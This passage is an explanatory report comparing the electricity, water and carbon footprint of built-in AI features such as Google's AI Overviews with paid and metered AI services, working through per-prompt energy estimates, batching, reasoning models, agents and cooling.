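# The environmental cost of built-in AI features compared with AI services people pay for

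## What built-in AI features are and how their footprint is counted

Built-in AI features are generative AI functions that software companies add to products people already use for another purpose, such as search engines, office suites, messaging apps and phones. Some run only when the user opens them, while others automatically show a summary, suggestion or translation. In *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) documented 90 recent additions of this kind over four months, in 53 interfaces ranging from Adobe Photoshop to Snapchat. They collected examples that they and their contacts came across, so the collection illustrates the variety of such features but doesn't measure how common they are.

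People also use AI as a standalone service, through a free chatbot, a subscription or a programming interface that charges by the amount used. Both built-in features and standalone services run mostly in data centres, which draw electricity and often use water for cooling. A fair comparison has to count the same things for both, and a single web search illustrates most of them.

### From a search to a data centre and back

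When someone types a question into Google, the request crosses the public internet to the edge of Google's network and goes on to a data centre, where the search system ranks pages from Google's index. For some queries a language model also runs, and the results include an AI Overview, an AI-written summary placed above the ordinary links. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), a customised version of Gemini, the company's family of language models, works with the ranking systems to produce a summary supported by top web results. Summaries appear when Google's systems determine that generative AI "can be especially helpful".

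People who use Google Search ask only for search results, but they may also get an AI summary, called an AI Overview. Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews in Google Search*, describes AI Overviews as a core part of Search that users cannot turn off. Users can select a "Web" filter to see only links, but only after the first page of results, including any AI summary, has come back. *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews* (Tangermann, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Google still offered no off switch.

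Producing the summary is a form of inference, which means running a trained AI model to get an output. The model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, divides the work into two phases. During "prefill", the model processes the input tokens, which include the user's message and everything the software has attached to it. During "decode", it generates output tokens one at a time. For a search summary, the attached material presumably includes text from the ranked pages, so a six-word question may become a much longer input. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that one chatbot response takes roughly 100 trillion calculations.

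*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the hardware that does this work for Google's Gemini assistant. The data centre's network sends each prompt to an "AI computer", which consists of one or more trays of accelerators (chips for AI arithmetic) connected to a host tray with an ordinary processor and memory. Google metered the power supplies of these machines for a day or longer and divided the energy by the number of prompts to get a figure in watt-hours (Wh) per prompt. One watt-hour equals 3,600 joules, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for six minutes.

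The Google team counts four components: the accelerators, the host's processor and memory, idle machines kept in reserve for traffic spikes, and the overhead of the building. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures the overhead by dividing a data centre's total electricity by the electricity its computers use. Google's fleet average of 1.09 means that cooling, power conversion and other overhead add 9% to what the computers draw. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the litres of water a data centre consumes per kilowatt-hour its computers use, and Google's figure is 1.15. Water counts as consumed if it evaporates or otherwise does not return to its source, so consumption can be much lower than withdrawal. *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) cites global estimates for 2023 of about 5,500 billion litres withdrawn for data centres and about 560 billion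 consumed.

The median text prompt to the Gemini assistant in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh, of which 0.02 Wh was data-centre overhead. At 1.15 millilitres of water per watt-hour, the remaining 0.22 Wh consumed about a quarter of a millilitre, or five drops. The measurement does not cover AI Overviews, which run on a different version of Gemini.

Every such figure depends on its measurement boundary, which sets what the count includes. Elsworth and colleagues leave out networks beyond Google's own, the user's phone or laptop, and model training. A count like this would therefore entirely omit an AI feature that runs on the phone's own chip.

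Leaving out training is easier to defend for a very heavily used service. Rottenberg and colleagues multiply 2.5 billion ChatGPT queries a day by 0.3 watt-hours per query and get 750 megawatt-hours a day, so about ten days of use would match the 7,200 megawatt-hours one estimate gives for training GPT-4. But the comparison covers only the final training run, and Ostrovsky notes that AI companies use many times as much computing for experiments and for models they never release.

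### Asking for AI and paying for it

People who object to built-in AI often object to having it forced on them. Raicu (2025), in *From "Surprise and Delight" to "Startle and Dismay"*, writes of "forced integration" and connects it with the energy and water demands of data centres. Contrasting forced AI with AI that people pay for conflates whether the user asked for the output with whether using more costs the user more.

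Unrequested output is text, images or other material that a feature generates without the user asking for it. Cost to the user here means the marginal price, which is what the user pays for one more use. Access is metered when the charge rises with use, usually per token or per credit. Both requested and unrequested output can come with metered or unmetered access.

| | No marginal price | Metered |
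|---|---|---|
| **User asked for the output** | A question to a free chatbot. Also: a prompt to the assistant in an office suite, or to a chatbot on a flat subscription below its cap | A prompt that a person sends through a programming interface that charges per token |
| **User did not ask** | An AI summary above free search results. Also: a summary that an office program generates unprompted, or automatic suggestions on a flat subscription | Background calls to a model by a coding tool that charges per token |

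Metered access is most familiar to programmers. According to GitHub's *Usage-based billing for organizations and enterprises*, the company prices the input, output and "cached" tokens (context that the model stores or reuses) used by Copilot, its coding assistant, and converts the total into credits worth one US cent each. Anthropic also bills by the token for its coding tool, Claude Code, and reports that it costs companies an average of about $13 per developer per active day.

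Metered usage can include output that the user did not ask for. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* stated that Claude Code used tokens for "some background functionality even when idle". One such function generated haikus that appeared while the user typed. The user had not requested these haikus, but their tokens still counted towards the bill.

Bundled AI comes inside a product sold mainly for something else and has no separate price. It belongs under "no marginal price" because the customer pays for the suite, perhaps more than before, as with Microsoft 365 in 2025, but the next AI summary adds nothing to the bill. Customers ask for some bundled features, such as when they type a request into an assistant, and get others without asking. Beignon and colleagues found that a person who creates a database in the note-taking program Notion gets an "AI Summary" field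 by default.

Flat subscriptions charge a fixed periodic fee, so additional use also adds no charge until the user reaches a cap. Claude Code can be billed this way or by the token. Anthropic's *Models, usage, and limits in Claude Code* explains that someone with a seat on a company plan draws on a pool of included usage and sees a message when it runs out, while someone who signs in with an API key has no hard limit and pays for every token. The tool otherwise behaves identically, so the same task should use the same amount of electricity either way.

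Some services combine features of built-in and paid AI. On 1 June 2026, GitHub moved all Copilot plans to monthly allotments of credits, with the option to buy more on paid plans (GitHub, 2026). Another request within the allotment costs no extra money but uses credits that the customer might want later. On paid plans, code completions, which appear as a programmer types, do not use credits, according to a Copilot guide from devopsabcs-engineering. A paying customer can therefore receive unrequested output at no extra charge, as a user of free search does. Deliberate use, meanwhile, is mostly unpaid. Ostrovsky estimates that over 90% of American AI users rely on free chatbots.

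### The footprint formula

The environmental cost of any of these arrangements over a given period is a product of four terms:

**footprint = users × times the feature runs per user × energy per run × water or carbon per unit of energy**

Suppose a feature runs ten times a day for each of a billion users. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published estimates, gives 0.34 Wh as the reference value for a short chat answer. At that rate, the feature would use 3.4 Wh per person each day, or 3.4 gigawatt-hours in total. Bahi estimates the load on the grid for a billion people by dividing the daily watt-hours per person by 24, which gives the average draw in gigawatts. For this feature, the average draw would be about 0.14 gigawatts, or 1.2 terawatt-hours over a year.

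The carbon estimate also depends on whether the company gets credit for its clean energy purchases. Google's 2024 emission factor was 94 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour with that credit and 345 grams without it. For the same electricity use, the imaginary feature's emissions would be about 320 tonnes a day with the credit and 1,170 without it.

A user count is of little use for estimating a feature's footprint without the number of times the feature runs. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining AI Overviews*, puts the feature's audience at over 2 billion people a month, but that figure doesn't show how many summaries each person sees.

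Multiplying energy per run by the number of runs gives a correct total only if the energy figure is a mean. Elsworth and colleagues publish a median, because small groups of prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy and would pull a mean away from the typical prompt. Multiplying that median by the number of prompts would probably underestimate the total.

The definition of a "run" matters even more. Bahi estimates that one task delegated to a coding agent, a program that calls a model many times in a row, uses about 150 Wh, some 440 times the energy of a short chat answer. The exact multiple is uncertain because the estimate rests on one analyst's usage logs, but a requested and metered service with few users can clearly use as much energy as a free feature with many.

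Each choice that a company, a customer or a government makes enters the formula at a particular place:

- **A default** changes the number of users and the runs per user. Switching a feature on for everyone gives it the product's whole audience, and the rule for when it triggers sets how often it runs.
- **A marginal price** gives users a reason to run the feature less, or to stop using it. It can also affect energy per run where the seller charges less for lighter models, as GitHub does.
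- **A smaller model** or a shorter answer lowers energy per run.
- **A cleaner grid** lowers carbon per kilowatt-hour and leaves electricity use where it was.

Reducing one term can also increase another. Google often cools its data centres with water because this reduces overhead electricity, so a data centre that switches to air cooling may save water but use more energy. Greater efficiency may encourage more use, which economists call a rebound effect when it cancels part or all of the saving.

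Rottenberg and colleagues cite figures that put growth in data centre workloads between 2015 and 2022 at 340%, and growth in energy use, excluding cryptocurrency, at 20 to 70%. Total energy use therefore rose even though energy per unit of work must have fallen by more than 60%. These figures do not show how much of the extra work resulted from computing becoming more efficient, because the number of internet users also rose by 78% over the same years.

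### Gross and net footprint

The formula gives the gross footprint, which is everything the feature consumes. The net footprint subtracts the footprint of whatever the AI output replaces. Rottenberg and colleagues call this replacement "substitution" and contrast it with "induction", in which a technology stimulates consumption that would not otherwise have happened. A complete net figure would have to include both effects.

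An AI Overview runs in addition to the search that triggered it, because the ranking systems still have to find the pages. It may replace the next search or a visit to a website. Google says AI Overviews help with questions that might previously have taken multiple searches, which would reduce the net footprint. It also reports that people who use AI Overviews search more, which would increase the footprint. Google gives no numbers for either effect.

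Google stated in 2009 that an average search used 0.3 Wh, and *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses the same value in its figure of about 0.3 gigawatt-hours for a billion web searches. If a summary used 0.24 Wh, like the median Gemini prompt, every five summaries would have to save users roughly four follow-up searches to break even on energy.

The 2009 figure is a weak basis for that sum. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) traces the popular claim that a ChatGPT request uses ten times the energy of a Google search to this figure. In 2023 John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, said that an exchange with a language model likely cost ten times more than a keyword search. A later estimate combined his remark with the 2009 figure and arrived at about 3 Wh per exchange. Search engines in 2009 matched words with much simpler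 methods, whereas today's use Transformer models, the type of neural network behind chatbots, so we can't infer from the 2009 figure how much energy a search without an AI summary uses now.

An AI answer that spares the user a website visit also avoids the data traffic of loading the page, but much of the saved energy would be in mobile networks and phones, which Google's boundary excludes. Modern pages fetch images, trackers and advertisements, and some keep refreshing while they are open. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025), which compared AI answers with web search for teachers in Sierra Leone, measured how much data result pages use when a phone loads them.

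## How much electricity one AI response uses

An ordinary text reply from a chatbot uses a few tenths of a watt-hour, according to most estimates from 2025 and 2026. Models that "reason" at length before answering can use ten to a hundred times as much. Energy use varies mainly with the number of tokens and the energy per token, which depends heavily on how many users share a chip.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

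Prefill keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy because they can process all the input tokens in parallel. Decode is less efficient because, for each new token, the chip has to read the model's parameters (the numbers the model learned in training) from memory, along with the "KV cache", which holds intermediate results for every earlier token. This can be a lot of data, since the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, needs at least 780 gigabytes of memory in its standard format.

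*TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recorded how much power each part of a server drew during the two phases, using Nvidia's H100, a common graphics processing unit (GPU). GPUs, the most widely used kind of AI accelerator, typically accounted for over 60% of the energy and fans for only a few percent. Longer prompts increased prefill's share of the energy.

Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, turned this process into a formula. Dividing a request's total GPU energy by the number of output tokens gives:

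**energy per output token = θ₁d²L × (input ÷ output) + θ₂dLR × (input + output ÷ 2) + (θ₀ + θ₃dL)**

Here "input" and "output" are numbers of tokens, *d* is the model's width, *L* is its number of layers, and the θs are constants the researchers fitted to measurements. *R* reflects the design of the cache, and a model with a smaller *R* stores less for each token.

The formula's first term is the energy used to read the prompt, spread over the tokens of the answer, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. The second is the energy used to read the cache, which grows with every token because later tokens have more text before them. The third is the energy used to compute the next token, which is constant for a given model. The formula's average error was about 12% across 13 open models on H100 GPUs, but it does not account for batch size.

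As an answer gets longer, the energy used per token falls at first and then rises. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a prompt of about 100 tokens, Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues put the minimum at around 330 output tokens. The total energy for the request keeps rising with length. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) likewise reports that longer outputs can use less energy per token but more overall.

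### A worked example

Suppose a model writes an answer of 500 tokens, or very roughly 375 English words, and each token takes 3 joules:

**500 tokens × 3 joules = 1,500 joules ≈ 0.42 Wh**

Three joules per generated token is realistic for a large model on 2020s hardware. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, measured roughly that much for a 235-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating inference by its energy use, lists about 3.5 joules for a model with around 65 billion parameters when an H100 handles eight requests at once. Storing the model's parameters in a more compact 4-bit format lowers that to about 1.2 joules. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) gives a lower figure of 0.37 joules per output token for a 120-billion-parameter model, calculated with a simplified formula based only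 on the number of parameters.

Handling several requests at once, called batching, saves energy because the chip can read the model's parameters once for the whole batch. In *Sample Count Is Not Enough*, Kashaniyan and Jannesari (2026) tested this with two small models answering school maths problems. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini used 2.63 joules per token when it generated one answer at a time and 0.66 when it generated eight at once. The batch produced about eight times as much text for about twice the energy. For the second model, energy per token fell from 2.22 to 0.46 joules.

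The eight answers were alternative attempts at the same problem, so batching requests from different users might not save exactly as much energy. If the large model in the worked example used 3 joules per token in a batch of eight, and the fourfold difference also held for it, a chip serving one user at a time would need about 12 joules per token, or 1.7 Wh for the 500-token answer.

GPU energy for one answer, in watt-hours:

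| Length of answer | 0.37 joules per token | 3 joules per token | 12 joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 500 tokens | 0.05 | 0.42 | 1.7 |
| 5,000 tokens | 0.5 | 4.2 | 17 |

The table uses the same energy figure for every token in an answer, which is a poor approximation for very long outputs. Yang and Armour had four models write tens of thousands of tokens and found that the last tokens each took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as those in the first 8,000. As the caches grew, fewer requests fitted into the chips' memory, so the batch shrank to between a fifth and a third of its original size, but the chips still drew about 80 to 90% as much power as before.

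Batching also makes each user wait longer. Phi-3-mini took an average of 8.9 seconds to produce eight answers together, compared with 5.1 seconds for one. A company that wants fast replies may therefore choose smaller batches, which use more energy per token.

A lightly used service needs more electricity per response because its machines draw power while they wait for requests. In 2022, researchers monitored BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, for 18 days. *Estimating the Increase in Emissions caused by AI-augmented Search* (Vanderbauwhede, 2024) reports that it used 914 kilowatt-hours for 230,768 requests, or about 4 Wh each. Only one request arrived every six or seven seconds, and the system did not batch them. A large commercial service can spread the same fixed electricity use over far more users.

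### Google's production measurement

Elsworth and colleagues measured how much energy Google's machines used while serving real users, so they did not need to assume a batch size or energy use per token. Their study, which Google released in August 2025, is the most detailed account of a commercial chatbot's energy use.

The team identified every model behind the Gemini app, including the supporting models that classify prompts and decide where to send them. It then matched each model to the machines running it. For each model, the calculation was:

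**energy per prompt = (power × hours, summed over all machines) × PUE ÷ number of prompts**

The result of 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt in May 2025 has four parts:

- **Active accelerators:** 0.14 Wh, or 58%
- **Host processors and memory:** 0.06 Wh, or 25%
- **Idle reserve machines:** 0.02 Wh, or 10%
- **Cooling, power conversion and other building overhead:** 0.02 Wh, or 8%

The full cost is thus about 1.72 times the energy of the active accelerators. The worked example's 0.42 Wh covers only GPUs, so applying Google's ratio raises it to about 0.72 Wh. Researchers had previously doubled GPU readings to estimate the total, according to Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?*

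Google also calculated a narrower figure of 0.10 Wh, which is closer to what laboratory benchmarks measure. It counts only the active accelerators, and only in the 10% of data centres that used the least energy per prompt. Vahdat and Dean (2025), two senior Google engineers, call it "an optimistic scenario at best" in *How much energy does Google's AI use?* Changing only which equipment and data centres are counted therefore changes the result by a factor of 2.4.

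#### What the median hides

To calculate Google's median energy per prompt, Elsworth and colleagues found the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and used the average for the model that served the prompt at the halfway point. They did not measure each prompt and pick the middle one, as the word "median" suggests. The result therefore doesn't reflect differences between prompts to the same model, and it stays the same however much energy the models above the halfway point use.

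If 90% of prompts went to a model that averages 0.24 Wh and 10% went to a reasoning model that averages 4 Wh, the median would be 0.24 Wh but the mean would be 0.62 Wh. The reasoning model would use almost two-thirds of the energy without affecting the published median. Google has not disclosed the real distribution, so readers cannot calculate the mean from the median.

The figure also covers only text prompts, not image or video generation. Mytton notes in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that Google never precisely defines a "prompt". Google's study leaves out training, devices and outside networks. It also leaves out the network inside the data centre, whose energy use Google judged negligible. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

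#### The 33-fold fall

Google reported that energy for the median prompt fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to better use of machines, which together give roughly 33. Several changes contributed:

- "Mixture-of-experts" models activate only a small part of the network for each token.
- Lower-precision numbers reduce the amount of data the chip has to move and process.
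- In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a larger one checks them together.
- Through distillation, Google used its large models to train smaller ones, such as Gemini Flash, which can also run in larger batches.

Google's figures imply that the median prompt in May 2024 used about 8 Wh. That is far above most estimates for chatbots of the time, and the way Google calculates the median may be part of the reason. If a lighter model replaced a heavier one at the halfway point, the median would drop sharply even if neither model had become more efficient. Elsworth and colleagues do not name the models, so readers can't tell how much of the fall came from such a switch.

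Google has not published a newer figure. Its web page *Innovating across our operations and supply chain*, which links to the company's 2026 environmental report, still gives the comparison between 2024 and 2025. Google warns in a footnote that energy per prompt may change as new models arrive and people use chatbots differently.

### OpenAI's figure and outside estimates

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post on 10 June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh (quoted in Willison, 2025). He did not explain how OpenAI calculated this figure, what equipment it covers or what counts as a query. Sasha Luccioni, an AI researcher then at the company Hugging Face, told Science News that a rigorous estimate would have to be a range.

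Outside researchers have to infer energy use from what they can observe. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) used the speed at which 30 models responded through their public programming interfaces to estimate how long each request occupied a server. It then multiplied that time by the request's assumed share of the server's power and by the data centre's PUE. For GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, the estimate was 0.42 Wh for a request with 100 input tokens and 300 output tokens.

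That result depends heavily on batch size, which OpenAI does not disclose. Jegham and colleagues assumed eight requests at a time because they reasoned that companies keep batches below 16 to reply quickly. In their formula, doubling the batch size to 16 would halve the estimate if speed and power stayed the same. They also had to guess the hardware, and inferred that GPT-4o mini ran on older chips because it responded more slowly than GPT-4o, a larger model. But responses can be slow for other reasons, and this method would count any delay as energy use.

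Microsoft researchers estimated the energy used per query in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, which first appeared in September 2025 and was published in *Joule* in 2026. They took benchmark data on how many tokens per second a fully loaded server can produce with large open models, then ran 10,000 simulations with different answer lengths, power levels and PUE values. For models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median was 0.31 Wh per query, and half of the results fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. The typical simulated query had 500 input tokens and 300 output tokens.

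| Source | Energy | What the figure describes | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues | 0.24 Wh | Median text prompt to the Gemini app, May 2025 | Power measurements in Google's data centres |
| Altman, quoted by Willison | 0.34 Wh | Average ChatGPT query, June 2025 | Not disclosed |
| Jegham and colleagues | 0.42 Wh | Short GPT-4o query, 2025 | Response speed and assumed hardware |
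| *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* | 0.31 Wh | Median query to a large open model, 2025 | Simulation from server benchmarks |
| Ostrovsky | 0.6 Wh | 100-word message to a free chatbot, 2026 | Estimate that includes a share of development |

The figures are close, but they do not measure the same thing. Google's includes idle machines, for example, while the Microsoft simulation assumes a busy server and adds reserve capacity only when it calculates totals for a whole service. Together, the figures support an estimate of a few tenths of a watt-hour for a short text reply, but they can't be used to rank Gemini, ChatGPT and the open models.

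Estimating total electricity use from the median query can give a figure that is much too low. The Microsoft researchers estimate that a billion queries would use 0.7 gigawatt-hours, or 0.7 Wh per query, which is more than twice their median. Some of the difference comes from a 31% allowance for uneven demand, spare machines and networking. Most of the rest comes from a minority of long answers.

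### The claim that a chatbot uses ten times as much as a search

For several years, the most widely quoted number was 3 Wh per ChatGPT request, or "ten times a Google search". The search figure, 0.3 Wh, came from Google's reply to a critic. In January 2009, the physicist Alex Wissner-Gross was reported to have calculated that a typical search produced 7 grams of carbon dioxide. Urs Hölzle, a senior vice president at Google, replied that this was many times too high. eWeek's *Green-minded Google Gets Red-faced Over Search Energy Consumption Claims* reported that Hölzle's figure included work done in advance, such as building the index. Google's *Energy and the Internet* (2009) repeated the figure that May.

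The "ten times" figure comes from a 2023 remark by John Hennessy, who had no connection to OpenAI and was talking about cost. The Microsoft researchers reject a 2023 estimate of 2.9 Wh as outdated because it assumes no batching and no specialised software for serving models efficiently.

The 3 Wh figure spread widely. *Misinformation by Omission* examined 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy consumption that were online in April 2025 and found that 53 gave the 3 Wh figure or the comparison with a search. Three-quarters of the articles gave an energy figure without mentioning its uncertainty or, in some cases, its source.

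The search figure is as outdated as the chatbot figure. Vanderbauwhede updated it for more efficient servers and data centres and estimated that a conventional search uses about 0.04 Wh, roughly a seventh of Google's 2009 number. The 2025 chatbot figures of 0.24 to 0.42 Wh are six to ten times that. The claim that a chatbot response uses ten times as much electricity as a search could therefore be roughly right, even though both numbers behind it are several times too high.

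However, Vanderbauwhede's update assumes that a search takes as much computing as it did in 2009, before search engines used Transformer models. An ordinary search may therefore use more than 0.04 Wh, which would make the ratio smaller. Google has not published a newer figure, so the ratio between a chatbot reply and a search is not a sound basis for judging how much electricity an AI feature adds.

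### Reasoning models and agents

The figures for short replies are a poor guide to heavier uses of AI. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the user may never see most of them. Science News describes tests by Maximilian Dauner and Gudrun Socher of Munich University of Applied Sciences in which standard models used an average of 38 tokens to answer a multiple-choice question and reasoning models used 544 more.

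Yang and Armour measured the energy use of 86 versions of open models on tests of maths, science, coding and other skills. In 44 cases, they could run the same model on the same hardware with reasoning on or off. Turning reasoning on multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised the test score by a median of 4.5 points. Eight of the 44 scored lower with reasoning on, partly because they reached the length limit before finishing an answer.

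Choosing a suitable model can save more energy than turning reasoning off. Among models that solved over 80% of a set of competition maths problems, GPU energy per correct answer ranged from 1.5 to 50 Wh, depending on the model and hardware. In one comparison, a model with reasoning used 27 times as much energy as a different model without it, but scored slightly lower overall. Storing parameters in 8 bits rather than 16 cut energy by about a quarter with almost no change in scores, so a company could make that change without its users noticing.

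Estimates vary much more for long requests to the largest models than for short replies. The Microsoft simulation gives a median of 3.9 Wh for answers of around 5,000 tokens, about 13 times its figure for a typical query. It gives 10.6 Wh for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Jegham and colleagues estimate over 33 Wh for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 with a 10,000-token prompt and a 1,500-token answer.

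Part of the gap comes from the different tasks and from the small batches that Jegham and colleagues assume. But the Microsoft figure may also be too low, because the researchers assume that a server's speed stays constant beyond 4,000 output tokens. Yang and Armour found that speed falls and energy per token rises in very long outputs. The Microsoft researchers also cite a benchmark measurement of DeepSeek-R1, with answers averaging about 11,000 tokens, that comes to 20.9 Wh after they adjust it to H100 hardware.

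AI agents, unlike chatbots, use much of their energy to process input. A coding agent typically sends the model its instructions, the conversation so far and large amounts of code with each request. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues cite data from GitHub Copilot's coding agent in which the median request had 68,000 input tokens but only 247 output tokens. Chat prompts had a median of about 750 to 1,050 input tokens.

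They applied their formula to such a request on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. GPU energy came to 1,788 joules, 13 times the 138 joules for a request with 5,000 input tokens and the same output. Most of the text had not changed since the agent's previous request, so a server can use prefix caching, which saves its earlier work and leaves only about 5,000 new tokens to process. This cuts the energy used to read the prompt by 93%. The total falls to 669 joules, still 4.8 times that of the shorter request, because the model reads the whole 68,000-token cache for every word it writes.

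A single request to a small model can use about 0.19 Wh. An agent may make dozens or hundreds of requests to complete a task, often to a much larger model, so estimates such as Bahi's 150 Wh for a delegated coding task are plausible.

### The missing figure for AI Overviews

No one has published a measured figure for the energy used by one AI Overview. Asked about the cost of AI answers in search for Scientific American's *What Do Google’s AI Answers Cost the Environment?*, a Google spokesperson said only that "machine costs" had fallen by 80% since the company first tested the feature. The spokesperson did not give a starting figure, so the percentage cannot be converted into watt-hours.

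AI Overviews may use less energy than a chatbot reply because the summaries are usually short and Google has a strong incentive to use a small, fast model for something that runs on so many searches. But the model probably has to process a lot of text from web pages before generating a summary. In the 5,000-token example from Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues, processing the prompt accounted for almost two-thirds of the energy. An estimate that counts only output tokens, like the worked example above, would miss most of the energy used by such a request.

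The whole 5,000-token request used about 0.04 Wh of GPU energy on the small Llama model, or roughly 0.07 Wh when other equipment is included using Google's ratio. A larger model or a longer input could use well over the Gemini app's 0.24 Wh. Applying the 0.24 Wh figure to an AI Overview is therefore a guess that could be several times too high or too low.

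## Water, carbon emissions and hardware behind a response

Engineers can measure the electricity a response uses at the machine that produces it. The response's water use and carbon emissions also depend on where the machine is, how the operator cools it and which power stations supply it. Most published water and carbon figures are calculated by multiplying the energy used by the average water use or emissions per unit of energy for a company's data centres or a regional grid. Using a different average can make the result several times larger or smaller.

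### Cooling water and power-station water

Almost all the electricity a computer draws ends up as heat. At an evaporatively cooled data centre, water absorbs this heat, and some of the water evaporates, carrying the heat away. A dry-cooled site passes the heat to the outside air and consumes little or no water, but it generally needs more electricity for fans or chillers. WUE measures direct water use, meaning water lost on site.

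Indirect water use happens at power stations. Coal, nuclear and many gas plants lose water when they cool the steam that drives their turbines, and hydroelectric reservoirs lose it by evaporation. Guidi and Dominici (2026), in *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, assume 0.7 litres per kilowatt-hour for gas, 1.9 for coal, 2.5 for nuclear and 8.0 for hydropower, with almost nothing for wind and solar. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes a data centre where all the water consumption was indirect, because it had a closed cooling loop and an on-site WUE of zero.

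Guidi and Dominici estimate that 472 large US data centres consume about 300 billion litres of water a year, three-quarters of it at power stations. Researchers dispute how much water to attribute to hydropower, partly because many reservoirs also serve irrigation and flood control. Attributing none to hydropower lowers the total to about 200 billion litres, but power stations still account for 63% of it.

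Estimates of average water use per kilowatt-hour also differ. Guidi and Dominici's totals work out at 1.95 litres, or 1.1 without reservoir evaporation. In *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*, de Vries-Gao (2025) calculates 3.4 litres for the US data centres of Apple, Google and Meta. He argues that the International Energy Agency's global figures, which imply about 1.0, are too low. Some of the gap may come from how reservoirs are treated, since the agency's figure is close to Guidi and Dominici's figure without reservoir evaporation.

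### The water behind one response

*ThirstyFLOPS* (2025), a study of supercomputers, adds the two kinds of water use together:

**water = computer energy × (WUE + PUE × litres per kilowatt-hour of electricity)**

The second term includes PUE because power stations supply the building's overhead as well as its computers. One litre per kilowatt-hour equals one millilitre per watt-hour, so energy in watt-hours gives water in millilitres.

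Because the formula adds overhead itself, the energy to enter for the median Gemini prompt is 0.22 Wh, which is the 0.24 Wh without overhead. For an evaporatively cooled site with Google's average WUE of 1.15, on a grid that consumes 1.95 litres per kilowatt-hour, the sum is:

**0.22 × (1.15 + 1.09 × 1.95) ≈ 0.72 millilitres**

For a dry-cooled site on the same grid, suppose that WUE is zero and that the extra electricity for cooling raises PUE to 1.25:

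**0.22 × (0 + 1.25 × 1.95) ≈ 0.54 millilitres**

Dry cooling saves 0.25 millilitres of water at the data centre and adds about 0.07 millilitres at power stations. The balance depends on the grid. The table's lowest and highest grid figures are those de Vries-Gao uses for Fort Worth in Texas and Prineville in Oregon.

| Water consumed by the grid | Evaporative cooling | Dry cooling |
|---|---|---|
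| 0.68 litres per kWh (Fort Worth) | 0.42 mL | 0.19 mL |
| 1.95 litres per kWh (average for large US data centres) | 0.72 mL | 0.54 mL |
| 11.3 litres per kWh (Prineville) | 3.0 mL | 3.1 mL |

On these assumptions, dry cooling stops saving water overall once the grid consumes more than about 7 litres per kilowatt-hour. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) also finds that cooling design matters less as the grid's water use rises.

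### Place and season

Meta reports that its data centre in Prineville used 1.38 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023. From that figure and the local grid's water consumption per unit of electricity, de Vries-Gao estimates that generating the electricity consumed 15.5 billion litres of water, about five times the 3.1 billion litres that all of Meta consumed directly in 2024. Meta's Fort Worth site used three-quarters as much electricity as Prineville, but the same method gives only 0.7 billion litres.

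Most of the 15.5 billion litres estimated for Prineville is presumably reservoir evaporation, possibly far away, because the Pacific Northwest relies heavily on hydropower. The figure therefore doesn't show how much water the town lost. A litre from a large reservoir may also matter less than a litre from a small aquifer in a drought. For these reasons, Guidi and Dominici map cooling water and power-station water separately. Heavy cooling use coincides with water stress mainly in the western and south-central United States, while the worst regions for power-station water are often in the east, where data centres draw on grids that burn a lot of coal and gas.

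A data centre with a very low annual average for water use could still draw heavily on a town's supply during a heatwave. According to TechRadar, Amazon's data centres had a water usage effectiveness (WUE) of 0.12 litres per kilowatt-hour in 2025, compared with 1.15 at Google and an industry average of 0.84. Amazon cools with air 90% of the time and uses water only when it needs to, which will mostly be in hot weather. If its computers ran at a steady load all year, an average of 0.12 would mean about 1.2 litres per kilowatt-hour during the remaining 10% of the time.

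Companies can choose a cooling system to suit the location. Google says it considers water cooling only where local water sources are healthy, and looks for alternatives such as air cooling or recycled water where the risk is high. PPC Land reports that Google designed a new data centre in Horndal, Sweden, to use air cooling after residents raised concerns about a nearby lake.

Google also pays for projects that restore or save water. *Google's water stewardship commitments for local communities* (Koley and Townsend, 2026) repeats the company's aim to replenish more water than it consumes. PPC Land reports that Google replenished 78% of its freshwater consumption in 2025. These projects do not change how much water each response uses, and they help the place that lost the water only if they are in the same river basin.

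### The dispute over Google's five drops

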